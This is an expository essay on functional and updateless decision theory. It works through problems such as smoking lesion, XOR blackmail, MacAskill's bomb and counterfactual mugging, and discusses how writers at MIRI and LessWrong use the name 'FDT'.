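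A UDT agent smokes if her prior treats the lesion as independent of what S returns, but conditioning doesn't guarantee this independence. Suppose she thinks she has a 50% chance of having the lesion, and that 90% of the procedures in people with the lesion return "smoke", compared with 10% of those in other people. She knows that she runs S but has not worked out what it returns. Conditioning on "S returns smoke" then raises her probability of having the lesion to 90%.

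```
Smoke:    0.9 × $10,000  +  0.1 × $990,000  +  $1,000  =  $109,000
Refrain:  0.1 × $10,000  +  0.9 × $990,000             =  $892,000
```

She refrains, although she conditioned on a mathematical statement and not on her act.

Evidential theorists answer the original problem with the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed. If the agent can feel the craving that the lesion causes, she can already judge from it how likely she is to have the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence. UDT's defenders could argue similarly that if the agent knew how common S was among people with the lesion, learning what S returns would give her no further evidence about her arteries. So a UDT agent smokes if she knows enough about her own program, while an FDT agent smokes however little she knows, provided that her graph is right.

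Little depends on this problem, though. Yudkowsky and Soares call it badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They agree with Eells that it is contrived to make an agent choose without knowing her own desires. They add that nobody in a population of evidential agents would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. The agent must therefore have learned of the correlation from people who decide differently from her, though she doesn't realise it.

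### An opponent who is only similar

In the lesion problem, a UDT agent may count a correlation that she ought to ignore. An FDT agent who faces an opponent similar to herself may ignore a correlation that she ought to count.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player $2 and mutual defection pays each $1. If only one player defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing. 80% of the time, the opponent makes the same choice as the agent, and otherwise the opposite one. Cooperating therefore has an expected payoff of 0.8 × $2 = $1.60, and defecting has one of 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $3 = $1.40. An FDT agent cooperates if her graph has an arrow from her procedure's output to the opponent's act, with a separate source of chance to account for the 20% of cases in which their choices differ.

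Suppose the opponent runs a different program that never refers to hers. The same people wrote both programs for the same purpose, and past results suggest that the programs agree 80% of the time. Conditioning on "S returns cooperate" makes it 80% likely that the other program cooperates, so Dai's agent gets the same two figures and cooperates. If the FDT agent's graph has a separate entry for each program and no arrow between them, she treats the opponent's chance of cooperating, c, as fixed. Cooperating is worth 2c and defecting is worth 2c + 1, so she defects.

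She could avoid this by adding an arrow, but FDT does not specify when two programs are similar enough to need one. Soares and Fallenstein raise the same difficulty about programs that never refer to the agent but whose outputs are correlated with hers. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, a forum post, argues that an updateless evidential theory is clearly preferable to an updateless causal one in some problems.

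### XOR blackmail

The XOR blackmail problem is a cleaner test than the lesion problem because the agent can know her own preferences and the tickle defence doesn't help. The agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a letter asking for it. The predictor sends the letter if and only if exactly one of "you have termites" and "you will pay" is true, a condition logicians call XOR. In the letter, the predictor explains all this and asks for the money.

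Suppose the chance of termites is 1% and the predictor is always right.

| Response to the letter | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, pays $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Refusing saves $1,000 × (1 − t) on average, where t is the chance of termites. The agent's policy affects whether she receives the letter, but it does not cause termites or give evidence of them. Every updateless agent therefore refuses, whether she evaluates policies by intervening or by conditioning, so the problem does not distinguish UDT from FDT.

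Soares and Fallenstein's original version had higher stakes. A researcher demands $100 million from an AI that trades shares. The AI has a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would lose it $150 million. An AI that would pay the researcher loses $100.2 million on average, while one that would refuse loses $0.6 million.

An evidential agent pays. Once she has the letter, paying means she has no termites and loses $1,000, while refusing means she has them and loses $1,000,000. She would also pay if the predictor were right only 99% of the time, because her expected loss would be about $1,102 if she paid and $500,000 if she refused.

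A causal agent refuses to pay because paying cannot remove termites. An FDT agent also refuses, but she disagrees about what would have happened if she had paid. The causal agent thinks she would still have received the letter, which would mean the infallible predictor had made a mistake. The FDT agent thinks the predictor would have foreseen the payment and, if she has termites, would not have sent the letter.

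### Updateful FDT gives two answers

MacDermott and colleagues claim that updateful FDT and evidential decision theory "intuitively disagree" on XOR blackmail. The two theories disagree only if the agent conditions on the letter before she intervenes on her choice.

Under their formula, she first intervenes on her choice, then conditions on having received the letter. Her choice affects her rule, which affects the forecast. If she supposes that she pays, the letter arrives only if she has no termites, and if she supposes that she refuses, it arrives only if she has them.

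```
Intervene, then condition on the letter:
  Pay:     no termites         loses $1,000
  Refuse:  termites            loses $1,000,000
```

She pays, just as the evidential agent does.

If she conditions first, she uses the letter to estimate the probability r that she has termites, and keeps r fixed while she varies her output. If she has termites and would have paid, the predictor would not have sent the letter, so she loses $1,000,000 but pays nothing. If she has no termites and would have refused, the predictor would not have sent the letter either, and she loses nothing.

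```
Condition on the letter, then intervene:
  Pay:     r × $1,000,000  +  (1 − r) × $1,000
  Refuse:  r × $1,000,000
```

Refusing is better unless r is 1. The value of r depends on how likely she thought it was, before the letter came, that she would pay. If she thought she was equally likely to pay or refuse, r is 1%, and her expected losses are $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing, the same as the updateless agent's. If she was sure she would pay, r is 0 and refusing would save her $1,000, so she changes her mind. If she was sure she would refuse, r is 1 and she expects to lose $1,000,000 either way, so she has no reason to switch. In Yudkowsky's summary of TDT, the agent conditions before she intervenes, so on a literal reading a TDT agent refuses.

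The definition of "do" that MacDermott and colleagues use implies that the agent pays, because it gives probabilities for the world after the intervention, and she conditions on her observation within that world. She must also intervene first to take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, as she does in their table. If she conditioned first, she would leave the $1,000 unless she was already nearly certain that she would take it. So neither order of intervening and conditioning makes her both take the two boxes and disagree with the evidential agent about the letter.

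She would also refuse if choosing an act had no effect on her rule. But then she would be an ordinary causal agent, who takes both boxes in the original Newcomb problem, whereas in the table, updateful FDT takes only one.

Another problem with letting the act affect the rule is that it makes the graph circular. The act determines the rule, the rule determines the forecast, the forecast determines whether the letter arrives, and the letter influences the act. The intervention cuts the last arrow, so the calculation still works. But MacDermott and colleagues had themselves argued that predictions should depend on an agent's rule rather than her act, to avoid such loops.

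### Neither account is fully formal

An FDT agent needs a graph of logical dependence, but nobody has given a general method for constructing one. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Pearl with showing how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but know of no comparable treatment for logical structure. They leave open whether Pearl's framework can provide one.

Part of the difficulty is recognising the same procedure in different physical systems. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein asked how an agent could tell that her opponent runs her algorithm if someone has written it in another programming language or disguised it. They also asked how changing one mathematical fact should affect others. If the agent's program had a different output, a program defined as "do what she does 80% of the time" would clearly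 change too, but the effect on a program that merely resembles hers is much less clear.

Dai's agent doesn't need to construct a graph, but she has to condition on false statements. If she is certain that S does not return Y, "S returns Y" has probability 0, and probabilities conditional on it are undefined. If she is only nearly certain, they may be misleading. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an evidential agent who can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she would then need a $1,000 check-up. If she is almost sure that she will take the $1, she takes it, because taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had hit her, leaving her $900 worse off.

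Dai's agent avoids the cosmic-ray problem because a ray could change what her body does but not what her program returns. However, if she supposes that her program returns something she thought almost impossible, she may suspect a mistake in her own reasoning. Troll Bridge, a puzzle known as a logical version of the smoking lesion, is built on this possibility. A troll will blow up a bridge if inconsistent reasoning leads the agent to cross it. An agent who conditions can take crossing as a sign that her reasoning is inconsistent and so stay put, while an agent who intervenes crosses. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* says that most people think the agent who intervenes is right, but that the lesson is unclear.

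Soares and Fallenstein also describe an approach that uses proofs instead of graphs or conditional probabilities. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, she goes through the actions, looking for a proof that the outcome would follow if her program returned that action. She takes the first action for which she finds a proof. In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, she starts with the $3 outcome and finds no proof that either action leads to it. She moves on to $2, proves that cooperating leads to it, and cooperates.

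This works only when she can prove what will happen, so it does not cover problems that involve chance. It also requires an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, which no computer could provide. And it can fail when she uses it to judge a different program. Suppose a program always returns "Low", although "Medium" would be better and "High" best. She can prove that it never returns "Medium". In logic, a false premise implies anything, so she can prove that if it returned "Medium", the best outcome would follow. If she checks "Medium" before "High", she recommends "Medium".

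The method avoids this error when the agent applies it to her own program. If she could prove that she would not take some action, she could also prove that taking it leads to the best outcome. She would then either take it, contradicting the first proof, or take another action that she had proved leads to the same outcome. But to extend the method from certain outcomes to expected utility, she would have to condition on her program's output, and she would again be conditioning on statements with probability 0.

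The logical inductors that Diffractor tried to use could supply the kind of probabilities Dai's agent needs, but they would require an impractical amount of computation.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz questioned whether the agent needs to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes a given action in this problem. Such agents are possible even if they do not follow FDT, so the supposition involves no logical contradiction.

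Yudkowsky and Soares had considered something similar, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They objected that the predictor models the function she actually uses, so she would have to imagine every predictor of that function responding as if it behaved differently, which again means supposing something impossible. This objection seems weaker in Newcomb's problem, because a predictor who had studied a different kind of agent would have forecast a different choice. It is stronger for a twin in another room, because the twin need not have been different if the agent had been, unless she also assumes that they would still have been twins.

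## Is functional decision theory a family of theories or one theory?

Writers disagree about what "FDT" means. Some use it for a group of theories that includes Dai's. Others mean the main formula that Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017, in which the agent compares actions without conditioning on what she has seen. Still others mean a rule for comparing whole policies, as MacDermott and colleagues did in their grid of six theories. A claim about FDT can therefore be true in one of these senses and false in another.

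### Why the theory got a new name

In *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, a LessWrong thread, a reader asked how FDT differed from TDT and UDT. One person replied that FDT was just UDT with new branding. Rob Bensinger, a staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a fuller answer.

Bensinger thought the name "UDT" was less likely to catch on, and it had come to mean several very different things. "UDT 1.1" was clearer but awkward to say. He had also heard someone describe UDT as FDT plus a theory of anthropics, the study of how agents should reason about their own place in the world. The added theory was that only decisions matter and that it makes no sense to ask what an agent should expect to experience. Bensinger wanted a separate name for the FDT part so that people could judge the two claims separately. For example, an FDT agent at the highway exit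 could drive on with probability 2/3 and still think it meaningful to say that she is probably at the first exit.

Soares added that Dai rejected the paper's causal-style graphs.

These reasons support different answers. An unattractive or ambiguous old name would justify renaming a single theory. But if FDT is UDT without the anthropics, it commits its followers to less, so more theories count as versions of it. Bensinger made a similar point in another comment, where he called FDT a name for the central cluster of UDT-like theories, excluding TDT. He said that one could accept it without accepting every idea about updatelessness that Dai or MIRI's researchers held. Another reader took FDT to be mainly a better formulation of TDT and UDT, not necessarily one that leads to better decisions.

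### FDT as an umbrella term

MIRI described FDT as broader than UDT from the start. In *New paper* (2017), which announced Soares and Levinstein's article *Cheating Death in Damascus*, MIRI called FDT a generalisation of Dai's UDT and a successor to TDT, which it said "made the mistake of conditioning on observations". The copy of the article on MIRI's website describes FDT's relation to both theories in the same way, and adds that FDT grew out of largely unpublished discussions among several collaborators.

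If FDT is described as a generalisation of UDT and a successor to TDT, then UDT is a version of FDT but TDT is not, because a successor can replace a theory without including it.

The glossary that opens *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, which Bensinger posted in August 2021, defines FDT as an umbrella term that Yudkowsky and Soares introduced for "UDT-ish approaches to decision theory". But the participants disagreed about which theories the term covers. Demski called FDT an overarching framework for theories in MIRI's style and said that it "may or may not be updateless", which makes TDT one version of it. Bensinger agreed that FDT was a framework but doubted that it was meant to include TDT. As he understood the intention, an FDT agent identifies with her algorithm and is updateless, and the theory leaves open whether she should intervene or condition to work out what depends on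 her choice.

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher at Open Philanthropy whose question prompted this exchange, found it confusing. He had thought of FDT as roughly an updateless version of causal decision theory, and he remembered FDT agents as paying in counterfactual mugging.

Demski used the term so broadly because he thought that almost everyone who had studied the matter agreed that an agent controls what sufficiently similar agents do, but that there was still reasonable disagreement about updatelessness. He had sometimes thought that updatelessness was doomed and that theorists needed another way to make agents pay in counterfactual mugging. A theory that did this would still be in MIRI's style.

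He also suggested splitting the algorithmic view on Garrabrant's third axis into two positions, in which an agent chooses either an action for all her instances at once or a policy. With the physical view and the other two axes, this gives twelve theories. Demski thought that TDT already contained the idea of controlling one's policy and lacked only updatelessness, although TDT's published formula compares actions.

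Whether twelve such theories are one theory or many also depends on how people count. Bensinger guessed that MIRI's researchers might sort ten decision algorithms into about eight decision theories, while a philosopher might sort them into about two. Philosophers have formalised causal decision theory in dozens of ways but still call it a single theory, and they could do the same with FDT. Bensinger explained that the 2017 paper calls FDT "a decision theory" because Yudkowsky and Soares were writing for mainstream philosophers.

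### The formula printed in 2017

Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as one theory. They claim to offer a single simple decision rule and write that their main equation defines it.

Their footnotes are less strict. They say in two of them that they prefer to compare policies, and in others they allow for an evidential version and acknowledge that some functional decision theorists don't fully endorse the equations. But they give no equation for the policy version.

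In the LessWrong thread, Slepnev called the paper a downgrade because it left out Dai's 2010 revision, which Slepnev's own posts on UDT had assumed as common sense. Bensinger replied by quoting the two footnotes about policies. Soares said he knew of no problem requiring the revision that didn't involve coordination between several agents. He added that not updating explained much of what he had once credited to choosing policies.

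A problem from the FDT paper illustrates Soares's second point. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within a day. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent has just received the letter saying that it is running. Suppose the blackmailer always recognises people who would pay, but wrongly predicts that 0.09% of those who would refuse will pay.

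```
Pay:     1 × (−$1,000)           =  −$1,000
Refuse:  0.0009 × (−$1,000,000)  =  −$900
```

The FDT agent refuses to pay, even after she receives the letter. She refuses whether she compares actions or policies, because only her response to the letter affects the result. Her refusal depends on counting the cases in which no letter comes. An updateful agent who takes the letter as given compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays.

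With an error rate above 0.1%, the FDT agent would pay too. Yudkowsky and Soares say she pays at 0.011%, but this must be a misprint for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost her only $110 on average.

Soares first claimed that the revision matters only when several agents must coordinate, but Slepnev refuted this in the thread with a single-agent example. An agent wakes in a red room or a blue one and must press button A or button B. A predictor works out which button she would have pressed in a room of the other colour, and she gets $100 if the two buttons differ. She faces the same problem as Dai's two copies.

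Another commenter's example also has just one agent, who is about to learn whether a mathematical statement is true and will then take action 0 or action 1. A predictor knows her source code, but not whether the statement is true. The predictor works out the probability x that she takes action 1 if the statement is false and the probability y that she takes action 1 if it is true. Her payoff is x − 100(x − y)².

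| Policy | x | y | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Action 1 only if the statement is false | 1 | 0 | −99 |
| Action 1 only if the statement is true | 0 | 1 | −100 |

Suppose she learns that the statement is false, and believes she would have taken action 0 if it had been true. If she compares only actions, she values action 1 at −99 and action 0 at 0, so she takes action 0. If she compares policies, she always takes action 1 and gets 1. Randomising barely helps her if she compares actions. With y fixed at 0, her best option is to take action 1 with probability 0.005, for a payoff of 0.0025.

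Soares accepted that his claim about multi-agent problems was wrong. He replaced it with a weaker one, that choosing policies matters only in problems that can be recast as ones where several agents must coordinate before any of them observes anything.

Some of the paper's general claims also don't follow from the main equation. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents always act as they would have precommitted to act, and that they never expect information to make them worse off. The agent with the red and green buttons is a counterexample to both claims. If she follows the main equation, she may press red in both rounds, although she would have committed to green. In that case, learning which round it is costs her $5. Both claims hold for an agent who chooses among policies.

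### Logical decision theory and the policy version

Arbital's introduction for philosophers does have an equation for the policy version, which it calls functional decision theory:

```
Q(s) = ( argmax over π of  Σ U(o) · P( "Q = π" ▷ o ) )(s)
```

Q is the calculation the agent runs and s is what she senses. The symbol ▷ means that she supposes a logical fact, here that Q outputs the policy π, and works out how likely each outcome would then be. As in UDT 1.1, she finds the best policy before she uses s.

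FDT's formula is updateless because s appears only outside the large brackets, so it does not affect the probabilities. Arbital attributes FDT's updatelessness to choosing policies, which isn't quite right, because an agent who conditioned on s before choosing a policy would still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Demski gave this example when Carlsmith asked how to tell such an agent from an updateless one.

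Arbital calls the wider family "logical decision theory" and says that no member is clearly ahead of the others in every respect. The family's shared principle is to choose as if controlling the logical output of one's decision algorithm. Yudkowsky gave almost the same slogan for TDT in 2009. A wider label was probably useful because the slogan also described every later theory, while "TDT" had become the name of one early version.

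Arbital describes TDT and proof-based decision theory as two special ways of working out what follows from a logical fact. TDT uses a causal diagram with added logical nodes, while proof-based decision theory uses a search for proofs like the one Soares and Fallenstein describe. This version of TDT can handle the standard problems, but it isn't clear that it can represent anything more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places.

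Arbital and MIRI's announcement use "TDT" differently. In MIRI's announcement, the term refers to a theory that makes the mistake of updating on observations. In Arbital, TDT is a method for calculating consequences, which an agent can use with or without updating on observations. Arbital also recommends writing problems like Parfit's hitchhiker in updateless form. A reader who learned the term from Arbital could reasonably believe that a TDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging, contrary to both MIRI's announcement and Demski.

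LessWrong's wiki is also inconsistent. According to a heading on its *Timeless Decision Theory* page, FDT has replaced TDT. The wiki article *Death in Damascus* refers to "the standard updateless form of logical decision theory", which implies that the family has other forms. In that problem, a man meets Death in Damascus, learns that Death will come for him the next day, and flees to Aleppo, where Death was expecting him. Yudkowsky and Soares add a $1,000 cost for fleeing, and their agent stays because Death will have predicted her location either way. In the wiki article, the updateless agent first asks how Death decides whom to speak to. This matters to her because her response to a warning might affect whether she gets one, whereas an agent who takes the meeting as given has no use for the question.

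### What each reading makes true

The table shows how some common sentences fare on each reading.

| Sentence | FDT as any theory in MIRI's style (Demski) | FDT as any updateless theory of this kind (Bensinger) | The main formula of 2017 | The policy version, with a logical graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem | true | true | true | true |
| FDT pays in counterfactual mugging | true of some versions | true | true | true |
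| FDT refuses the blackmailer above | true of some versions | true | true | true |
| FDT smokes in the lesion problem | true of some versions | true of some versions | true | true |
| FDT solves the problem of Dai's two copies | true of some versions | true of some versions | not guaranteed | true |

The "not guaranteed" in the last row reflects the trouble that UDT 1.0 had with the same problem.

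The choice of reading also matters when agents reason about one another. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten people who can each pay $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If they all know that everyone follows causal decision theory, nobody votes unless they expect the other nine to. If they all know that everyone follows FDT, each reasons that the others will decide as she does, so they all vote and gain $999,000 each.

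An FDT agent can most safely infer that other FDT agents will choose as she does if "follows FDT" picks out one procedure. Suppose that one voter compares actions, another compares policies and a third updates on what she sees. All three might well vote, but an agent can't infer this just from their belonging to the same family. She has to judge whether their procedures would agree in this case. Even agents who follow the same published equation may not be exact copies, because the variable each one intervenes on represents the equation's output given her own beliefs. An agent with different beliefs intervenes on a different variable, and the theory doesn't specify how the two are linked.

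### Which reading fits the texts best

The evidence favours Bensinger's version of the claim that FDT is a family of theories. On this view, FDT covers updateless theories whose agents choose as if they were determining the output of their decision procedure, and its proponents may disagree about how to work out what depends on that output. The published equation is then a simplified member of the family, and Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the version that chooses policies.

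MIRI must have meant more than the printed equation when it called FDT a generalisation of UDT. The equation compares actions by intervening in a graph, which covers neither UDT 1.1's choice of policies nor Dai's use of conditioning. Soares also recalls trying to leave room for Dai's approach, which would have been pointless if the equation defined the whole theory.

The best evidence that FDT is one theory is what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about their equation defining it, together with the abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), which presents FDT as "a novel decision theory". Bensinger's point about philosophers' usage explains both, since causal decision theory is one theory in the same loose sense. But he made that point afterwards and did not co-write Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, so it counts for less than Soares's recollection.

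Demski's broader usage has less support in the 2017 texts, since both MIRI's announcement and the paper's main equation exclude updating. The broader usage is understandable, though, because the principle in the paper's abstract doesn't mention observations, so an agent who asks which output of her decision function would yield the best outcome may be following TDT.

Some people also use the name FDT more narrowly, only for the more causal-looking variants of UDT, such as Carlsmith's "updateless CDT". They do so because the paper explains FDT in terms that causal decision theorists would recognise. Bensinger regretted this usage. Under it, Dai's own theory isn't a form of FDT, so FDT could not be a generalisation of his theory.

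### How people use the name now

Researchers who need precision often avoid the name "functional decision theory". For example, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport stated their 2025 results on self-modification for UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1, so readers know whether the agent chooses actions or policies.

Forum writers use the name "FDT" less carefully. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* claims that many accomplished philosophers who work in industry accept "some flavor of FDT", which treats FDT as a family. The forum post *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, from July 2026, instead calls FDT the main LessWrong-style decision theory and attributes a definite verdict to it. In its example, an agent must choose between two boxes and can see a live bomb in the left-hand one. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases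 put the bomb there because it expected her to choose the right-hand box. If it had expected her to choose the left-hand box, it would have kept that box empty. The post says that FDT recommends the left-hand box. This is correct for the main formula of 2017 and for the policy version. But an updateful agent who takes the sight of the bomb as given chooses the right-hand box, so anyone who uses "FDT" as broadly as Demski does would have to attribute the verdict to updateless FDT.

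## Should an agent ignore what it has seen, and how much of it?

An agent takes the left-hand box while looking at a bomb, pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, and hands over $100 in counterfactual mugging because she is updateless. The philosophers Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill have based objections on choices like these, and defenders of updateless choice disagree about how much of what she has seen an agent should ignore.

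### Why an agent might want to stop updating

Suppose an updateful agent knows that Omega may one day offer her counterfactual mugging. Before the coin lands, being someone who pays has an expected value of $4,950, so she would rewrite her decision rule then if she could. The wiki article *updateless decision theory* compares this to a common human inconsistency. Many people would rather have $200 in 53 weeks than $100 in 52 weeks, but a year later they would rather have $100 now than $200 next week. An updateless agent avoids this kind of reversal because she evaluates her options with the same probabilities throughout.

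In the discussion of Martín Soto's 2024 post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Dai turned this into a test of whether an agent who could switch to any decision theory would keep the one she has. Another commenter pointed out that an updateful agent can avoid defeating her own plans without becoming updateless. She can foresee that she will refuse to pay and so never plan to, which philosophers call sophisticated choice. Dai answered that she still fails his test, because before the toss she would switch to a theory whose followers pay. Soto counts a theory as stable only if its followers never need to make commitments, and the commenter thought this came close to begging the question. Failing the test shows that the agent would prefer a different theory before the toss, but not that she chooses badly after it.

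Updateless agents also do well on the wider class of problems that Arbital counts as fair for them. One of its examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a way to split some money, say $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. An updateful responder accepts an offer of $1 because the alternative is nothing, so a proposer who can predict her offers $1. If the responder would refuse anything below $5, the same proposer offers $5.

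### What the agent can already see

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz called FDT's recommendations in such cases insane. In his version of blackmail, the victim can avoid ruin by paying $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will happen to her again. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because people who would refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz replies that the victim has already received the threat, so she can no longer choose to avoid it. He would say the same to someone who sees $1,000,000 in box B and still leaves the $1,000 behind.

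He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises, so he also examines whether FDT agents end up richer, as claimed. As in the transparent Newcomb problem, the answer depends on whether one counts all agents or only those who find the million.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents do at least as well as their rivals in every "fair" problem, meaning one in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves or would behave in it. Schwarz objects that "depends" can mean different things. An evidential theorist would read it as a matter of evidence, while a causal theorist would call even Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff depends on box contents that the agent can't affect. Schwarz found no neutral sense of the word in which FDT agents always do best. The same objection applies to Arbital's wider class of problems, where success will impress only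 someone who already thinks it fair to reward an agent for what she would have done.

In one of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "no children", he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. If he follows FDT, he therefore has children and is miserable, whereas he would stay childless if he took his own existence as given.

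Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) raises another puzzle about which agents do better. In a population of mostly UDT agents and a few causal agents, random pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without knowing each other's type. With the payoffs from the twin version and 90% UDT agents, each UDT agent cooperates and expects $900,000. Each causal agent defects and expects 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000. The causal agents do better, yet the UDT agents would not gain by defecting, since they would all defect and get $1,000 each.

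Schwarz thinks agents can get the benefits another way. If someone would rather ruin a blackmailer than submit, refusing is her best act even by causal decision theory's standards, and blackmailers who can predict this will leave her alone. Likewise, a prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will cooperate. Such people would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz believes problems like that practically never arise in our world.

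In the comments, one reader argued that if the predictor is perfect, nobody who would refuse ever gets the threat, so the case in which an FDT agent loses is impossible. If the predictor is merely good, the reader argued, that case is rarer than the ones in which she gains. Schwarz answered that the better test of a theory is how its followers do across many decision problems, however those problems came about. A reader also quoted a reply from LessWrong that the person facing the threat may be only a hypothetical version of herself. Schwarz said he was sure he was not hypothetical.

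### The bomb

MacAskill gave a stark version of the objection in 2019. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left-hand box contains a live bomb, and she will burn to death if she takes it. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb on the left because it predicted that she would take the right-hand box. If it had predicted that she would take the left, it would have left that box empty. It made a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't influence anyone else.

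Let D be the amount of money she would consider as bad to lose as burning to death, and suppose she takes the left-hand box for free if she finds it empty.

```
Take Left on seeing a bomb:    10⁻²⁴ × D
Take Right on seeing a bomb:   (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100
```

If D is $10 million, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of $10⁻¹⁷. Taking Right is the better policy only if D is more than about $10²⁶. If the predictor erred once in 1,000 cases, Left would have an expected cost of $10,000, so the updateless agent would pay the $100 to take Right.

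An updateful agent who takes the bomb as given compares $100 with death and takes Right. Followers of the updateful FDT that MacDermott and colleagues defined do this, because they first suppose a choice and then keep only the possibilities that fit what they see. But conditioning on the observation doesn't always lead an agent to take Right. If she first infers from the bomb that the predictor was probably accurate, and then supposes that her procedure had returned "Left", she concludes that there would have been no bomb. On that reading of TDT, she too takes Left, unless she had already been almost certain that she would. If D is $10 million, she takes Right only if her prior probability of doing so was less than about one in ten billion billion.

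MacAskill appealed to a general principle he called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each of her options will bring should choose the one that brings the most. Someone who accepts this principle must also take both boxes when she can see the million, and refuse to pay the driver once she is in the city.

The principle also creates a difficulty for one-boxers in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Suppose a friend can see into box B. Whatever he sees, he will tell the agent that she would be richer taking both boxes, and she knows this before she asks. If she takes only box B when it is closed but would take both if it were open, she is ignoring advice she already knows he would give. A defender of updateless choice can use this to argue that she should choose the same way whether the box is open or closed, and a two-boxer can agree.

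Defenders reply directly to MacAskill with the calculation above. Of a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, about one burns and the others each save $100. A critic can accept this and still think that the one looking at the bomb should save her life.

If the predictor works by simulating the agent, a causal agent might also take Left. Suppose the predictor shows the simulation a bomb and the agent cares only about the real person. If she expects to take Left, the real person almost never sees a bomb, so anyone seeing one is almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left saves the real person $100. But if she expects to take Right, she is as likely to be real as simulated, and taking Left would have about a 50% chance of killing her. Either expectation gives her reason to act as she expects, so the possibility that she is simulated doesn't settle what she should do.

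### Updateless choice as a commitment

In 2026 one sympathetic writer proposed dropping the claim that taking Left is the rational act. Instead, the agent makes one resolution now, to always do whatever it would have been good to commit herself to. Decision theorists would then study which acts are rational, while the developers of FDT and UDT would study what such a resolution covers. The agent takes Left as someone might keep a promise that has become a burden, admitting that Right would be better for her at that moment, and nobody has to claim that she can change the past.

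Much of the dispute with Schwarz is then about the word "rational". He agrees that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent should consider how predictors will treat it. But the resolution gives people who haven't made it no reason to follow it. In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Julian Stastny asked why someone who wasn't already a UDT agent might act like one, and found that the answer affects which offers she should accept.

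| Her reason for paying in counterfactual mugging | Does it apply if she had no earlier chance to commit? | Does it apply if a mathematical fact replaces the coin? |
|---|---|---|
| She committed herself in advance | no | only if she didn't know the fact when she committed |
| She cares what happens in the world where the coin landed the other way | yes, if she thinks it likely enough that such a world exists | no, unless she cares about impossible worlds |
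| She may be in Omega's simulation | yes | unclear |
| She has rejected every updateful theory | yes | disputed |

If Omega made its prediction before she committed herself, the decision theory she started with also matters. A former evidential agent may have a reason to pay, but a former causal agent has none, as with an offer to bind herself after the forecast.

The simulation argument has a gap too. Omega might study an agent who wants paperclips by simulating one who reasons identically but wants staplers. If the simulated agent follows causal decision theory, she has no reason to benefit the real one, whose goals she doesn't share. Stastny thought most of the case for UDT came from objections to updateful theories, mainly that their followers need self-locating credences, which can lead them to accept losing bets.

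Caring about other possible worlds also bears on the problem of indexical values in Dai's 2023 list. These values refer to the person who holds them, such as wanting money for *this* copy of oneself. Before Omega copies an agent, she has equal reason to help both future copies. Afterwards each copy wants the money for herself, so the original would have liked to change the copies' values in advance. A UDT agent avoids this conflict because her utility function ranks whole histories of the world and does not refer to "me". Dai observed that humans do seem to have indexical values, and left open what they should do about them.

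### When the coin is a fact of mathematics

Omega could use a distant digit of pi instead of a coin toss. A digit used this way is called a logical coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is even, Omega pays her $10,000, provided it predicts that she would have paid had the digit been odd. The agent doesn't know the digit beforehand, so she thinks odd and even are equally likely, and being willing to pay seems worth $4,950 on average, as it did with the coin.

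The digit turns out to be odd. With an ordinary coin, heads could have come up, and an updateless agent keeps giving it half the weight. But the digit could not have been even. If the agent ignores her observations and reasons fully about mathematics, she works out the digit herself, gives "even" probability 0, and refuses to pay.

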